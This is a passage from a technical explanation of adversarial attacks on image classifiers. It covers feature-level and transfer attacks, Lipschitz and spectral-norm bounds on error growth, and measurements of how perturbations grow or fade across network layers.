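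A larger activation error did not mean more misclassifications on this network. In a separate test with a budget of 4/255 and five steps, the Feature Disruptive Attack changed 97.69 percent of ResNet-152's predictions, cross-entropy PGD changed 99.50 percent, and the Carlini-Wagner version, which had disturbed the last hidden layer least, changed 99.60 percent.

The extra disturbance did affect the scores below the top class. Among images whose predicted class changed, the original class fell on average to rank 380 out of 1,000 under the Feature Disruptive Attack, compared with 247 under PGD with cross-entropy loss and 22 under PGD with the Carlini-Wagner loss. The Carlini-Wagner loss compares only two logits, so minimising it can leave the original class ranked near the top.

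The Feature Disruptive Attack also changed more predictions on some larger networks. On PNASNet-Large, it changed 99.0 percent, against 92.6 percent for cross-entropy PGD. Ganeshan and colleagues attribute the gap to vanishing gradients in the output attacks. But PGD ran for only five steps, which is a weak test, so some of the advantage might disappear against a stronger attack. On a network trained with adversarial logit pairing, a form of adversarial training, PGD changed more predictions, 85.0 percent against 80.0 percent.

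The activation error matters most when another program uses the activations. Ganeshan and colleagues attacked a captioning program whose image encoder started as Inception-V3, an ImageNet classifier, and was then trained for two million more steps. They computed the attacks on the original Inception-V3 only. On CIDEr, which measures agreement with captions written by people, the program scored 103.2 on clean images, 48.0 on images attacked with cross-entropy PGD, 4.9 on images from the Feature Disruptive Attack, and 2.8 on white noise. Cross-entropy PGD, which attacks the predicted class, left much usable information in the activations even though the classifier's answer was wrong.

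### Finding a harmful activation error first

An attacker can instead let the later layers determine which activation error to aim for. Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, propose a Latent Attack with two steps, which the program repeats in turn:

1. Run PGD on the activations at one layer, as if they were the input, to find nearby values that make the remaining layers misclassify.
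2. Run gradient steps on the image, within the pixel budget, to bring its activations as close as possible to those values.

They based the limit for the first step on the average activation error that ordinary adversarial inputs cause at that layer.

Kumari and colleagues tested the attack on adversarially trained networks, with budgets of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for the colour images. A lower robust accuracy means a stronger attack:

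| Data | Latent Attack | PGD | PGD steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90.78 | 92.52 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10 | 47.46 | 47.41 | 10 |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.87 | 23.01 | 10 |

Only the MNIST result is a clear gain. One difficulty is that the smallest activation change that crosses the decision boundary may not come from the smallest input change, so the first step can select activations that no permitted input produces. In the example network with a budget of 0.02, FGSM succeeds, with a margin of −0.03. The smallest activation change that brings the margin to zero is (0.073, −0.012), but the input that produces it is (0.562, 0.476), whose second number has moved by 0.024, which exceeds the budget. The permitted input with the closest activations is (0.565, 0.480), and its margin is still 0.028. A second round lowers the margin to about 0.010.

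The Latent Attack worked best close to the input, at the first layer for MNIST and CIFAR-100 and at the second for CIFAR-10. The layers after these make up nearly the whole network, so the attack's first step closely resembles PGD on the input. That may be why the two attacks give such similar results.

### Transfer to other networks

Attacks on hidden layers have a clearer advantage when the attacker must work from a substitute network. The usual explanation is that networks trained on similar data learn similar activations, even if their final layers differ. Researchers call these activations features and the attacks feature-level attacks.

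Attacks that copy activations do not always transfer well to other networks. In Sabour and colleagues' experiments, other networks misclassified 54 percent of the attacked images on average, usually as a class other than the guide's. Inkawhich and colleagues designed their attack to transfer and tested it against a ResNet-50. The figures below are the percentage of attacked images that the ResNet-50 misclassified, followed by the percentage it put in the chosen class, for their attack and for the strongest of three attacks on the output.

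| Substitute network | Layer attacked | Attack on the output | Attack on the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-10 | 21 of 22 | 84.12 / 42.53 | 91.49 / 75.13 |
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 6 of 14 | 76.19 / 37.72 | 80.81 / 55.64 |
| DenseNet-121, ImageNet | 7 of 22 | 47.75 / 2.25 | 80.58 / 2.57 |

On ImageNet, the attack on the layer raised the error rate by almost 33 percentage points but hardly changed how often the network predicted the chosen class. The two ImageNet networks apparently share enough structure for the same disturbance to make both misclassify an image, but not enough for it to make both predict the same wrong class.

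These results are for the best layer, which Inkawhich and colleagues found by trying many, so they somewhat overstate the method's performance. However, the ranking of layers hardly depended on the target network, so an attacker could find a good layer by testing layers on another network. In a test on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, they chose the layer by analysing the substitute alone. With DenseNet-121 as the substitute and five targets, the attack beat the best output attack by an average of 9.2 points in how often it caused an error and 10.3 points in how often it produced the chosen class.

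Attackers can also use a hidden layer to improve an existing attack. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability With an Intermediate Level Attack* (2019) starts from a finished adversarial image and adjusts it to enlarge the change at a hidden layer, even if the direction of that change shifts a little. The rationale is that ordinary white-box attacks overfit to the network used to compute them.

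### Which layer makes the best target

The table above shows that the best layer to attack isn't at a fixed depth. It was near the end of one network, in the middle of another and in the first third of another. Inkawhich and colleagues found two properties that the good layers had in common. Images of different classes had clearly different activations there. The attacked images also moved further along the two directions in which clean images vary most, while the total pixel change tended to be smaller. Neither property reliably identified the best layer, and the researchers describe the evidence as inconclusive.

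A follow-up study, *Transferable Perturbations* (2020), offers the partial explanation that activations shift with depth from being specific to the task and data to being specific to the individual network. An attack on a very late layer would then exploit peculiarities that other networks lack. With a very early layer, the problem is instead that many layers still separate the disturbance from the output. Inkawhich and colleagues left out the first two layers of VGG19 because disturbing them had very little effect on the classification.

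More recent work fits this account. *Towards a 3D Transfer-based Black-box Attack via Critical Feature Guidance* (2025), which attacks classifiers of three-dimensional point clouds, found that transfer was best from the substitute network's Conv2 layer. It attributes this to the layer capturing critical features without overfitting to the substitute. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026), which attacks language models that accept images, argues that relying on the final layer alone limits transfer. Its method uses several vision networks as substitutes and chooses the intermediate layers by comparing gradients rather than fixing their depth in advance.

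The choice of units within a layer also matters. *NAT* (2025) found that earlier attacks, which train a second network to generate the disturbance, produced nearly the same pattern whatever the input image. Most of the activation error fell on a small set of neurons that represented one concept. A large distance at the layer could therefore come from damage to one concept that the target network might hardly use. To avoid this, *NAT* builds disturbances against individual neurons.

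The usual reason for maximising distance at a hidden layer, given in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability for Hyperspectral Image Classification Using 3D Structure-invariant Transformation* (2025), is that this distance correlates with distance at the output. But the ResNet-152 results show that it can be only weakly related to misclassification. The strongest recent methods also no longer treat all activations alike. In the benchmark *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), the best feature-level attack was BFA, which separates activations that support the current answer from those that oppose it and suppresses those specific to the substitute model. Better ways of weighting activations also consistently improved on FIA, the older method that introduced such weights.

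## How an error grows or shrinks from one layer to the next

A layer can stretch an error in one direction and shrink an equally long error in another. The effect depends on the layer's weights and on which of its units are active. For a small error, the effect can be calculated by multiplying the error by a matrix, and repeating this for each later layer gives the error in the output.

### Multiplying the error by each layer's Jacobian

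Suppose a layer receives activations h in the clean run and h + e in the disturbed run. Its units then compute the sums Wh + b and Wh + We + b, which differ by We. If the error is small, the activation function multiplies each entry of We by its slope at the clean sum:

error after the layer ≈ D · W · error before the layer

Here D is a diagonal matrix of the activation function's slopes. For a ReLU, the slope is 1 for active units and 0 for inactive ones, so D sets the errors of inactive units to zero and leaves the others unchanged. The product DW is the layer's Jacobian.

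The error leaving one layer enters the next. Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018), in *On Generation of Adversarial Examples using Convex Programming*, chain the rule in this way to get the error at the output. If the last layer L has no activation function, the result is:

output error ≈ W_L · D_{L−1} · W_{L−1} · … · D₁ · W₁ · input error

This product is the Jacobian of the whole network. The slopes in it come from the clean run, so the same disturbance can have different effects on different inputs, even with the same weights. In the example network, both hidden units are active for the input (0.55, 0.50), so D₁ is the identity matrix and the Jacobian is W2·W1, with rows (−5, 7) and (6, −6).

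For a ReLU network, the rule is exact until a unit switches on or off, and then it can be badly wrong. For example, FGSM missed the misclassification at (0.56, 0.44) for the input (0.48, 0.52). The rule gives a logit error of zero for the move between these two points, but the true error is (−0.72, 0.72). Balda and colleagues recommend a higher-order expansion for changes that the Jacobian maps to zero. This works for smooth activation functions but not for ReLU, whose higher derivatives are zero wherever they exist.

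An exact version of the rule uses each unit's average slope between its clean sum and its disturbed sum. For ReLU, this average lies between 0 and 1. Calculating it requires both the clean and the disturbed run, so the exact rule can only explain an error after the disturbed run, not predict it beforehand.

### Three input changes of equal length

The gain of a layer is the length of the error leaving it divided by the length of the error entering it. Three changes to the input (0.55, 0.50), each with a Euclidean length of about 0.071, have very different gains:

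```
change of the input:      (0.05, −0.05)   (0.05, 0.05)   (−0.05, 0.05)

error before the ReLU:    (0.20, 0)       (0, 0.10)      (−0.20, 0)
activation error:         (0.20, 0)       (0, 0.10)      (−0.10, 0)
logit error:              (−0.60, 0.60)   (0.10, 0)      (0.30, −0.30)

gain of layer 1:           2.83            1.41           1.41
gain of layer 2:           4.24            1.00           4.24
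total gain:               12.0             1.41           6.0
new margin:               −0.75            0.55           1.05
```

The change (0.05, −0.05) is the FGSM attack, and it is the only one of the three that causes a misclassification.

The change (−0.05, 0.05) is the attack with its signs reversed. It lowers the first hidden unit's sum from 0.10 to −0.10, but the ReLU clips this to zero, so only half of the error passes through. The answer would have stayed the same without the clipping, because this error favours class 0. The full error would have raised the margin even further, to 1.65.

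The last two changes produce activation errors of exactly the same length, 0.10, which is about 9.5 percent of the length of the clean activations. Their output errors have lengths of 0.10 and 0.42.

### The largest possible gain

Every matrix has a set of perpendicular directions that it stretches by fixed factors, called singular values. The largest singular value is the spectral norm, written ‖W‖, and the matrix can't stretch any vector by more than this factor. W1 stretches the direction (1, −1) by √8 ≈ 2.83 and the direction (1, 1) by √2 ≈ 1.41, so its spectral norm is 2.83. The spectral norm of W2 is 4.30.

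The ReLU cannot add to this growth. Suppose a unit's sum is a in one run and b in the other. If both are positive, the ReLU preserves their difference. If neither is positive, both outputs are zero and the difference disappears. If a is positive and b is not, the outputs differ by a, which is no more than a − b. Since no entry of the error grows, its length can't grow either.

Szegedy and colleagues make the same argument for max-pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in each group. The argument requires groups that do not overlap, because otherwise an error in one activation could appear in several outputs. Contrast normalisation, which divides a layer's activations by a measure of their overall size, can enlarge an error when the activations are small. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* proves that the softmax at least halves the length of any error in the logits, correcting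 an earlier published Lipschitz constant of 1 to 1/2. The FGSM attack on the example network comes close to this limit, with an error of 0.85 in the logits and 0.41 in the probabilities.

For a plain ReLU network, these facts combine into a worst-case bound:

‖output error‖ ≤ ‖W_L‖ · … · ‖W₁‖ · ‖input error‖

Unlike the first-order rule, this holds for changes of any size. The product of the spectral norms is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest gain over all pairs of inputs. For the example network, the bound is 2.83 · 4.30 = 12.17, slightly above the attack's gain of 12.0. The gain is below the bound because the attack's activation error is entirely in the first hidden unit, the direction (1, 0), whereas W2 stretches the direction (0.99, −0.17) most.

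The exact Lipschitz constant is easy to find for two hidden units because they have only four on/off patterns, and the network is linear within each. The spectral norms of the four Jacobians are 12.04, 12.00, 1.41 and 0, so the constant is the largest, 12.04. Each additional unit can double the number of patterns. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Syed and Hu, 2025) notes that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves it efficiently for all large networks.

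A bound on the gain also limits how small a successful attack can be. An output error of length d can lower the margin by at most √2·d, so a change of class requires an input change of length at least

margin / (√2 · Lipschitz constant)

Using the product bound instead of the exact constant gives 0.0261 for the example input, and the nearest input where the two classes tie is 0.0264 away. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, prove the equivalent result for changes to a network's weights and credit the input version to Li and colleagues. If only W2 changes, the constant is the length of the activation vector entering W2, which is 1.05 here. The change must then have a Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) of at least 0.30 to flip the answer.

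The division by the constant matters because a small gain alone does not guarantee robustness. Szegedy and colleagues' statement that small bounds rule out adversarial examples holds only when the bounds are small relative to the margin. Dividing W2 by 1,000 lowers the product bound to 0.012 and the margin to 0.00045, and the network still misclassifies exactly the same adversarial inputs. Methods that train networks with proven guarantees therefore have to control both the margin and the gain.

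### How loose the bound becomes in deep networks

Szegedy and colleagues computed an upper bound on the gain of each layer in AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier with eight layers of weights. Zou, Balan and Singh (2018), in *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks*, did the same for the convolutional layers of another trained version:

| Layer | Szegedy and colleagues | Zou and colleagues |
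|---|---|---|
| Convolutional 1 | 2.75 | 0.26 |
| Convolutional 2 | 10 | 6.78 |
| Convolutional 3 | 7 | 6.54 |
| Convolutional 4 | 7.5 | 13.39 |
| Convolutional 5 | 11 | 16.09 |
| Fully connected 1 | 3.12 | |
| Fully connected 2 | 4 | |
| Fully connected 3 | 4 | |
| Product | about 793,000 | about 2,510 |

The two products cover different parts of the network, so they cannot be compared directly. The larger one extends to the logits but leaves out AlexNet's normalisation layers, while the smaller one stops after the last convolutional layer. Szegedy and colleagues caution that large bounds do not by themselves imply that adversarial examples exist.

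Zou and colleagues compared their bound with actual gains. For AlexNet, they drew a million random pairs of ImageNet photographs and divided the distance between each pair's activations after the last convolutional layer by the distance between the two images. They repeated this for GoogLeNet, a deeper classifier that they treat as 21 stages. For AlexNet, they also calculated the largest gain for very small changes around each of 500 photographs. To do this, they deleted the inactive units from the weight matrices, multiplied the matrices together and found the spectral norm of the product.

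| Estimate of the largest gain | AlexNet | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|
| Product bound | 2,510 | 9.67 trillion |
| Very small changes around 500 photographs | 1.44 | not calculated |
| Pairs of different photographs | 0.00732 | 0.0484 |

The estimates from photographs are lower limits, because the largest gain in a sample cannot exceed the largest gain over all possible images. AlexNet's true constant therefore lies between 1.44 and 2,510, and GoogLeNet's between 0.0484 and 9.67 × 10¹². Zou and colleagues believe that 1.44 is nearly exact, partly because photographs from a single class gave a similar range of values and images of pure noise gave smaller ones. This is weak evidence about the maximum over all possible images, since an optimiser that searched for the image with the largest gain might find a much higher value.

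Part of the gap arises because, as in the example network, the error leaving one layer does not point in the direction that the next layer stretches most. The ReLU and pooling layers also bring activations closer together. When Zou and colleagues removed the ReLUs and repeated the test on pairs of photographs, the largest ratio rose from 0.00732 to 0.0908 for AlexNet and from 0.0484 to 1,100 for GoogLeNet.

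Small overestimates of how much each stage can amplify an error compound with depth. In GoogLeNet, none of the 21 stages has an upper bound on this gain above 7.7. If each bound were four times the actual gain, the product of the bounds would be about 4.4 trillion times the product of the actual gains.

The two estimates from photographs differ for another reason. Two unrelated photographs are far apart, and the line between them rarely follows the most stretched direction at either end. The gain around a photograph is also high only for tiny changes and falls quickly as the changes grow.

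Even so, the most stretched direction is useful to an attacker at larger distances. Zou and colleagues moved 50 images along it until AlexNet's classification changed. The change needed was about 1 percent of the image's length as a vector, or roughly 2 or 3 levels out of 255 per colour value. Most of the 1,000 random directions they tried for each image were less effective at the same distance.

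Some of the looseness in the product bound is avoidable. The bound has only one number per layer, so it treats an activation error 2.83 times the input error as possible in any direction after the first layer, although the second hidden unit's error in the example network can be at most 1.41 times the input error. A method called LipSDP assigns an adjustable number to every hidden unit and uses the fact that the ReLU's average slope lies between 0 and 1. For the example network, it gives the exact constant, 12.04.

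LipSDP is too slow for very large networks because it solves a large optimisation problem over matrices. A faster method, ECLipsE-Fast, uses one number per layer but adjusts it to the earlier layers, and gives a bound of 12.10. Syed and Hu generalise its formula and report tighter bounds with a similar amount of computation. All these methods bound the gain over every possible input, so their bounds can be far above the gain around any particular photograph.

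### Why random noise does less harm

An attacker can put the whole disturbance into the most stretched direction, whereas random noise spreads over all of them. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, quantify the effect of noise with a measure called noise sensitivity. For a function M and a clean vector x it is

ψ(M, x) = average of ‖M(x + ‖x‖·η) − M(x)‖² / ‖M(x)‖²

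where η is a list of independent, normally distributed random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Noise sensitivity is thus the average squared relative error after M. When M is a matrix, the average has an exact formula, which takes three steps to prove:

1. Because M is linear, the error is ‖x‖·Mη, and its squared length is ‖x‖²·‖Mη‖².
2. Entry i of Mη is the sum of Mᵢⱼηⱼ over all j. When this sum is squared, the products of different η's average to zero and each ηⱼ² averages to 1. The average square of the entry is therefore the sum of the squared weights in row i.
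3. Adding up the rows gives the sum of all the squared entries of M, which is ‖M‖_F², the squared Frobenius norm.

The result is

ψ(M, x) = ‖M‖_F² · ‖x‖² / ‖Mx‖²

Since ‖Mx‖ is at most ‖M‖·‖x‖, the noise sensitivity is at least ‖M‖_F² / ‖M‖². This ratio is the stable rank of M, a rough count of the directions that M stretches about as much as the one it stretches most.

The same formula lets us compare noise with an attack of equal length. The list η has n entries, so its squared length averages n. M multiplies this average by ‖M‖_F²/n, which is the average squared stretch over n perpendicular directions. For example, if a layer with 10,000 inputs stretches one direction by a factor of 10 and leaves lengths in all perpendicular directions unchanged, an attack can grow tenfold, while noise typically grows by about half a percent.

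The contrast between adversarial changes and random noise is greatest for a single number such as the margin, which to first order responds to only one direction in the input, its gradient. An attack along the gradient changes the margin √n times as much as typical noise of the same length, where n is the number of input values. For a handwritten digit of 784 pixels, √n is 28. Szegedy and colleagues found a gap of roughly this order in their experiments. Noise with a standard deviation of 1, about 17 times the average size of their adversarial changes, made the digits hardly readable, but the network still classified 51 percent of them correctly.

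Whether noise grows relative to the clean activations also depends on how much the layer stretches those activations. Arora and colleagues describe this with the layer cushion. For a layer with weight matrix A, the cushion is the largest number μ for which

μ · ‖A‖_F · ‖h‖ ≤ ‖Ah‖

holds for the activations h that enter the layer on every training input. For a single input, 1/μ² is exactly the noise sensitivity of A at h. With n numbers entering the layer, the relative size of typical noise falls if μ is greater than 1/√n and rises if μ is smaller.

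In the example network, W2 shrinks the clean activations (0.10, 1.05) to 0.77 times their length and stretches typical noise to 3.08 times its length. The cushion for this input is 0.18, well below 1/√2 (about 0.71), so the noise quadruples relative to the activations. The network is unusually fragile here because its larger weights all belong to the hidden unit that is barely active.

Trained networks are usually better aligned with their inputs. Arora and colleagues compared a trained VGG-19, a convolutional network with 19 layers of weights, with a randomly weighted version. Training on CIFAR-10 greatly increased the layer cushion, especially from the eighth layer onward, and injected noise shrank relative to the signal as it passed through the trained network. A network can fit its training data without becoming this well aligned. Of two AlexNets that fit all their training labels, the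 one trained on true labels had larger cushions than the one trained on shuffled labels. It classified 77.22 percent of new images correctly, compared with 9.86 percent for the other.

Arora and colleagues extend the cushion across several layers by replacing A with the Jacobian between those layers. This linear approximation holds as long as the noise switches few units on or off, and they found that deviations from it were small for the kind of noise they studied.

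But a large cushion does not protect against an attack. A layer has a large cushion only if it stretches the clean activations strongly compared with most other directions, and an attacker who can push the activations along the same directions gets the same large gain.

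## Measured errors layer by layer in attacked networks

Spectral norms limit how much an error can grow, but only measurement can show how much it does grow in a trained network. In the example network, relative errors separate the FGSM attack from a change of the same length in another direction:

```
change of the input:              (0.05, −0.05)    (0.05, 0.05)

relative error of the input:           9.5%            9.5%
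relative activation error:            19.0%            9.5%
relative error of the logits:          105%           12.4%
```

The attack's error ends up larger in norm than the clean logits, while the other error hardly grows. Measurements in large image classifiers mostly show the same contrast, but they differ on whether an attack's error grows steadily or jumps at a few layers.

### Pixel errors that grow back

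Liao and colleagues tested their image-cleaning networks, called denoisers, in front of Inception v3. They trained the denoisers on 210,000 attacked images made from 30,000 photographs, with the L1 distance between the denoised and clean pixels as the loss. Of the two designs, the bottleneck denoiser passes the image through a narrow middle layer, while the subtracting denoiser estimates the disturbance and subtracts it from the image.

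The test attacks were FGSM on Inception v3 and a four-step version of FGSM on three networks at once, including Inception v3. With a budget of 16 levels out of 255, the results were:

| Image given to Inception v3 | Pixel error | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 76.7 |
| Clean, after the subtracting denoiser | 0.0150 | 75.3 |
| Clean, after the bottleneck denoiser | 0.0360 | 58.3 |
| Attacked | 0.0437 | 14.4 |
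| Attacked, after the subtracting denoiser | 0.0164 | 13.8 |
| Attacked, after the bottleneck denoiser | 0.0360 | 36.7 |

The subtracting denoiser removed more than 60 percent of the pixel error, but accuracy still fell slightly. The bottleneck denoiser left over twice as much error but gave a much higher accuracy. The subtracting denoiser also changed clean images by 0.0150, which lowered accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points. An error of nearly the same size, 0.0164, lowered accuracy far more when it was left over from an attack. This leftover error must still have pointed largely in the attack's direction.

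To trace the perturbation left after denoising, Liao and colleagues calculated the relative activation error at each layer, averaged over 30 images made with the four-step attack. For images cleaned by the subtracting denoiser, the error started low and grew from layer to layer. At the top layer, it was close to the error for attacked images that had not been denoised, and far above the error for images with Gaussian noise. They call this growth the error amplification effect.

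Liao and colleagues then retrained the subtracting design with a different loss, the distance between the logits of the denoised image and those of the clean image. Accuracy at the same budget rose to 69.2 percent, and the error at the final layer fell almost to the level of random noise, but the pixel error was larger than in the attacked images. They conclude that this denoiser removes some of the attack and adds a disturbance that counteracts the rest.

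Only the loss differs between the two versions, so the loss must account for the gain in accuracy. This is good evidence that a smaller pixel error is the wrong target. It is weaker evidence about the hidden layers, because an image whose logits match those of the clean image gets the same label whatever its hidden-layer activations are.

The attacks also had a serious limitation, because they used the classifier's weights but ignored the denoiser. Liao and colleagues call them white-box, but acknowledge in a footnote that "oblivious" would be the correct term. An attacker who has the weights of both can treat them as one longer network and run PGD through all of it. Yun and colleagues write that defences which clean up the input often fail against attacks adapted to them. The 69.2 percent is therefore only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and possibly a very loose one. The pixel loss would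 still fail under a better attack, which could only lower the 13.8 percent further.

### Random noise that fades

Arora and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the input of one layer in a trained VGG-19, with a norm 10 percent of that of the clean activations there. They repeated the test from several starting layers, and the relative error fell rapidly as the noise passed through the later layers.

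This is the opposite of the amplification in Inception v3, but the two experiments differ in network, images, norm and point of entry as well as in the type of disturbance. The Gaussian curve that Liao and colleagues measured in Inception v3 is a better comparison because it uses the same network and measure. There too, noise ended far below the remainder of an attack.

Szegedy and colleagues found on handwritten digits that noise can be much larger than an attack and still do less damage. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) confirmed this on ImageNet in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*. They used a gradient method to look for the smallest successful attack on each image, then drew 2,000 random changes, up to ten times as large as that attack, around each vulnerable image. The attack succeeded on 97 percent of images with a VGG19 and 94 percent with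 a ResNet50. Of those images, only 1.4 and 2.5 percent respectively were misclassified under any of the random changes.

Noise did more harm on smaller images. Sutton and colleagues split CIFAR-10 into two-class tasks and trained a network on each. Random changes up to twice as long as the attack affected 0.2 percent of the vulnerable test images, changes up to five times as long affected 2.6 percent, and changes up to ten times as long affected 41 percent. (These are medians over the tasks.)

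The last figure is surprisingly high. With 3,072 input numbers and a flat decision boundary near the image, a random change ten times as long as the shortest attack would cross the boundary less than once in ten million draws. Either the boundaries around many of these images are curved, or the gradient method often missed the shortest attack. A ratio between noise and attack sizes therefore depends partly on how close the attack came to the shortest one.

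### Growth concentrated in a few stages

Yun and colleagues built their detector of adversarial inputs on the hypothesis that an attack's error grows mainly at a few places in the network. To test it, they took the squared error per unit, d, at successive stages and calculated the growth from one stage to the next:

A_k = d_{k+1} / (d_k + 0.0001)

The small constant prevents division by zero. They first measured this growth for harmless changes (random crops, horizontal flips and random noise). They set a benign limit for each transition at the mean growth plus three standard deviations. They then repeated the measurement with FGSM, PGD, the Carlini-Wagner attack and AutoAttack.

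The tests covered three datasets and four networks, which makes twelve combinations. On average, growth exceeded the benign limit at one or more transitions for 87.5 percent of the attacked images, against 3.6 percent of the harmlessly changed ones. The largest single A_k made up 70 percent of the sum of all the A_k for an attacked image. The rows below average the two networks of each family, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 or VGG-11 and VGG-13:

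| Dataset and family | Attacked images beyond the benign limit (%) | Share of the largest transition (%) | Most frequent place of the largest transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 93.6 | 82.9 | Last hidden layer to logits |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 96.3 | 64.9 | Last hidden layer to logits |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 83.8 | 55.3 | Third to fourth residual stage |
| CIFAR-100, VGG | 83.1 | 78.6 | Fourth to fifth convolutional stage |
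| ImageNet, ResNet | 85.4 | 73.5 | Third to fourth residual stage |
| ImageNet, VGG | 82.8 | 65.8 | Input to first convolutional stage |

Growth exceeded the limit for 99.9 percent of images under PGD and 93.9 percent under FGSM, but for only 79.8 percent under AutoAttack and 76.4 percent under the Carlini-Wagner attack. This fits an earlier result on ResNet-152. Ganeshan and colleagues found that PGD with the Carlini-Wagner loss disturbed the last hidden layer least and changed the most predictions.

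Yun and colleagues counted every attacked image, whether or not the attack succeeded, so some of the images within the limit may be failed attacks. That is plausible for the Carlini-Wagner attack, which left a separate network, a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, with 47 percent accuracy. AutoAttack reduced the same network's accuracy to zero. If it was as effective on the other networks, many of its images within the limit were misclassified without unusual growth.

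Using flips and crops as the harmless changes probably exaggerates the contrast, and noise is a fairer comparison. A flip or a crop alters most pixels by a large amount, and an error that starts out large has less room to grow. Consistent with this, Zou and colleagues found that the gain in AlexNet was far lower between two unrelated photographs than for tiny changes.

Yun and colleagues report a related test that combines the largest A_k with a score for unstable outputs and sets the alarm threshold so that 5 percent of harmless images exceed it. The test caught 96.1 percent of attacks when the harmless images were all crops and 97.8 percent when they were all flips. It distinguished attacks less well when the harmless images were all noisy, catching 79.8 percent.

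### Gradual growth or a sudden jump

Errors appear to grow gradually in Inception v3 but mostly in one jump in the twelve combinations. Much of this difference could come from how the growth was measured. Growth factors multiply from layer to layer, but the 70 percent figure is a share of their sum, which gives the largest factor too much weight.

The error does not really jump at either layer of the example network, since the two layers' gains under the FGSM attack are 2.83 and 4.24. The squared error per unit grows by a factor of 8 from the input (0.0025) to the hidden layer (0.02), and by a factor of 18 from there to the logits (0.36). The larger factor is 69 percent of the sum of the two (18/26).

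The effect is stronger in a deeper network. If the squared error doubles at each of seven transitions and grows 33-fold at an eighth, the eighth accounts for 33/47 of the sum of the growth factors, again 70 percent. But the seven doublings together multiply the squared error by 128, more than the 33-fold jump does. A share of 70 percent is therefore compatible with mostly gradual growth.

The number of units per layer also affects the squared error per unit. A standard ResNet-18 has 512 units in its last hidden layer. If an error keeps the same length from there to the logits, the squared error per unit rises 51-fold with the 10 logits of CIFAR-10 and fivefold with the 100 logits of CIFAR-100, but falls by about half with the 1,000 logits of ImageNet. As one would expect from this arithmetic, the largest step was most often the one to the logits in all four CIFAR-10 networks and in none of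 the others. Layer size doesn't distort the comparison with the benign limits, because the harmless changes pass through the same layers.

Two further differences could make the same growth look gradual in one study and abrupt in the other. Liao and colleagues averaged their curves over 30 images, and an average can rise smoothly even if each image has a jump at a different layer. Yun and colleagues calculated the share for each image separately, but they grouped the layers into seven or eight transitions. The last residual stage of ResNet-34 contains six convolutional layers, so a large step there could be six smaller ones. Measuring the logarithm of the growth at every layer for each image would be a better test, because these logarithms add up to the logarithm of the total growth.

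### Distance, angle and nearest neighbours

In *Propagated Perturbation of Adversarial Attack for well-known CNNs*, Yoon, Kim and Jang (2019) found that the same error rose sharply by one measure and nearly vanished by another. They tested five convolutional classifiers trained on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, using 1,000 training images and attacks computed on a separate network, ResNet-18. At selected layers, they measured the Euclidean length of the error divided by the number of units, and the cosine distance between clean and attacked activations.

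The scaled length stayed small through the convolutional layers and rose sharply at the last layer, which gives the logits. The cosine distance rose or fluctuated through the convolutional layers, then fell almost to zero at the logits in four of the five networks.

Part of the jump is an artefact of dividing the Euclidean length of the error by n, the number of units in the layer. If every unit is off by 0.1, the length is 0.1·√n and the scaled error is 0.1/√n. This is 0.001 for a layer of 10,000 units and 0.007 for 200 logits, a sevenfold increase even though the error per unit is the same. The last layer was also the only one that Yoon and colleagues measured without a ReLU to shrink the error.

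The predicted class can change even when the cosine distance between the original and attacked logits is near zero. For example, the logits (10.0, 9.9) and (9.9, 10.0) favour different classes, but the cosine distance between them is about 0.00005.

Yoon and colleagues also tested whether the jump matters by changing the last layer of DenseNet-201. Replacing its fully connected layer with a convolutional one had little effect on the distances. Adding a softer version of the ReLU after the last layer reduced the scaled length and increased the cosine distance. Under the stronger of two iterative attacks, accuracy was 38.9 percent for the original network, 37.1 percent with the convolutional layer and 38.3 percent with the added activation function. The length of the error at the logits evidently doesn't determine accuracy here.

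Neither length nor angle reveals whether the activations have moved towards a wrong class. Asadi, Sarfi and colleagues (2019), in *Diminishing the Effect of Adversarial Perturbations via Refining Feature Representation*, tested this directly. At each of four layers of a VGG16, they looked for the clean training image with the most similar activations, and counted how often it had the correct class. The figures are percentages for MNIST digits, with an L∞ budget of 0.3:

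| Layer | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.5 | 69.2 | |
| 7 | 98.9 | 44.5 | 18.5 |
| 10 | 98.2 | 26.4 | 7.6 |
| 13 | 96.8 | 23.3 | 4.8 |

The network's own accuracy under FGSM was 19.9 percent. The decline is spread over many layers, but most of it happens by layer 10. This supports the view that errors grow gradually, and it doesn't depend on the scale of the activations in different layers. However, a change of 0.3 is very large, and smaller attacks on photographs might disrupt the early layers less.

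### Residual connections and vision transformers

In a plain network such as VGG, an error has to pass through every layer's weights. A residual connection gives it a way around them. A block with such a connection adds its input h to the result F(h) of its own layers, so an error e leaves the block as

e + F(h + e) − F(h)

The first term carries the error forward at its full length, so the block can shrink the error only if the change in F(h) partly cancels it.

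The twelve combinations show no sign that growth is steadier in ResNets than in VGGs. Averaged over the three datasets, growth exceeded the benign limit for 87.6 percent of attacked images in the ResNets and 87.4 percent in the VGGs. The largest transition accounted for 70.6 percent of the sum in the ResNets and 69.8 percent in the VGGs. Its location differed between the families only on ImageNet, where it was at the first stage in the VGGs and the last residual stage in the ResNets. The two families also differ in depth and other details, so the similar averages don't rule out a steadying effect from residual connections.

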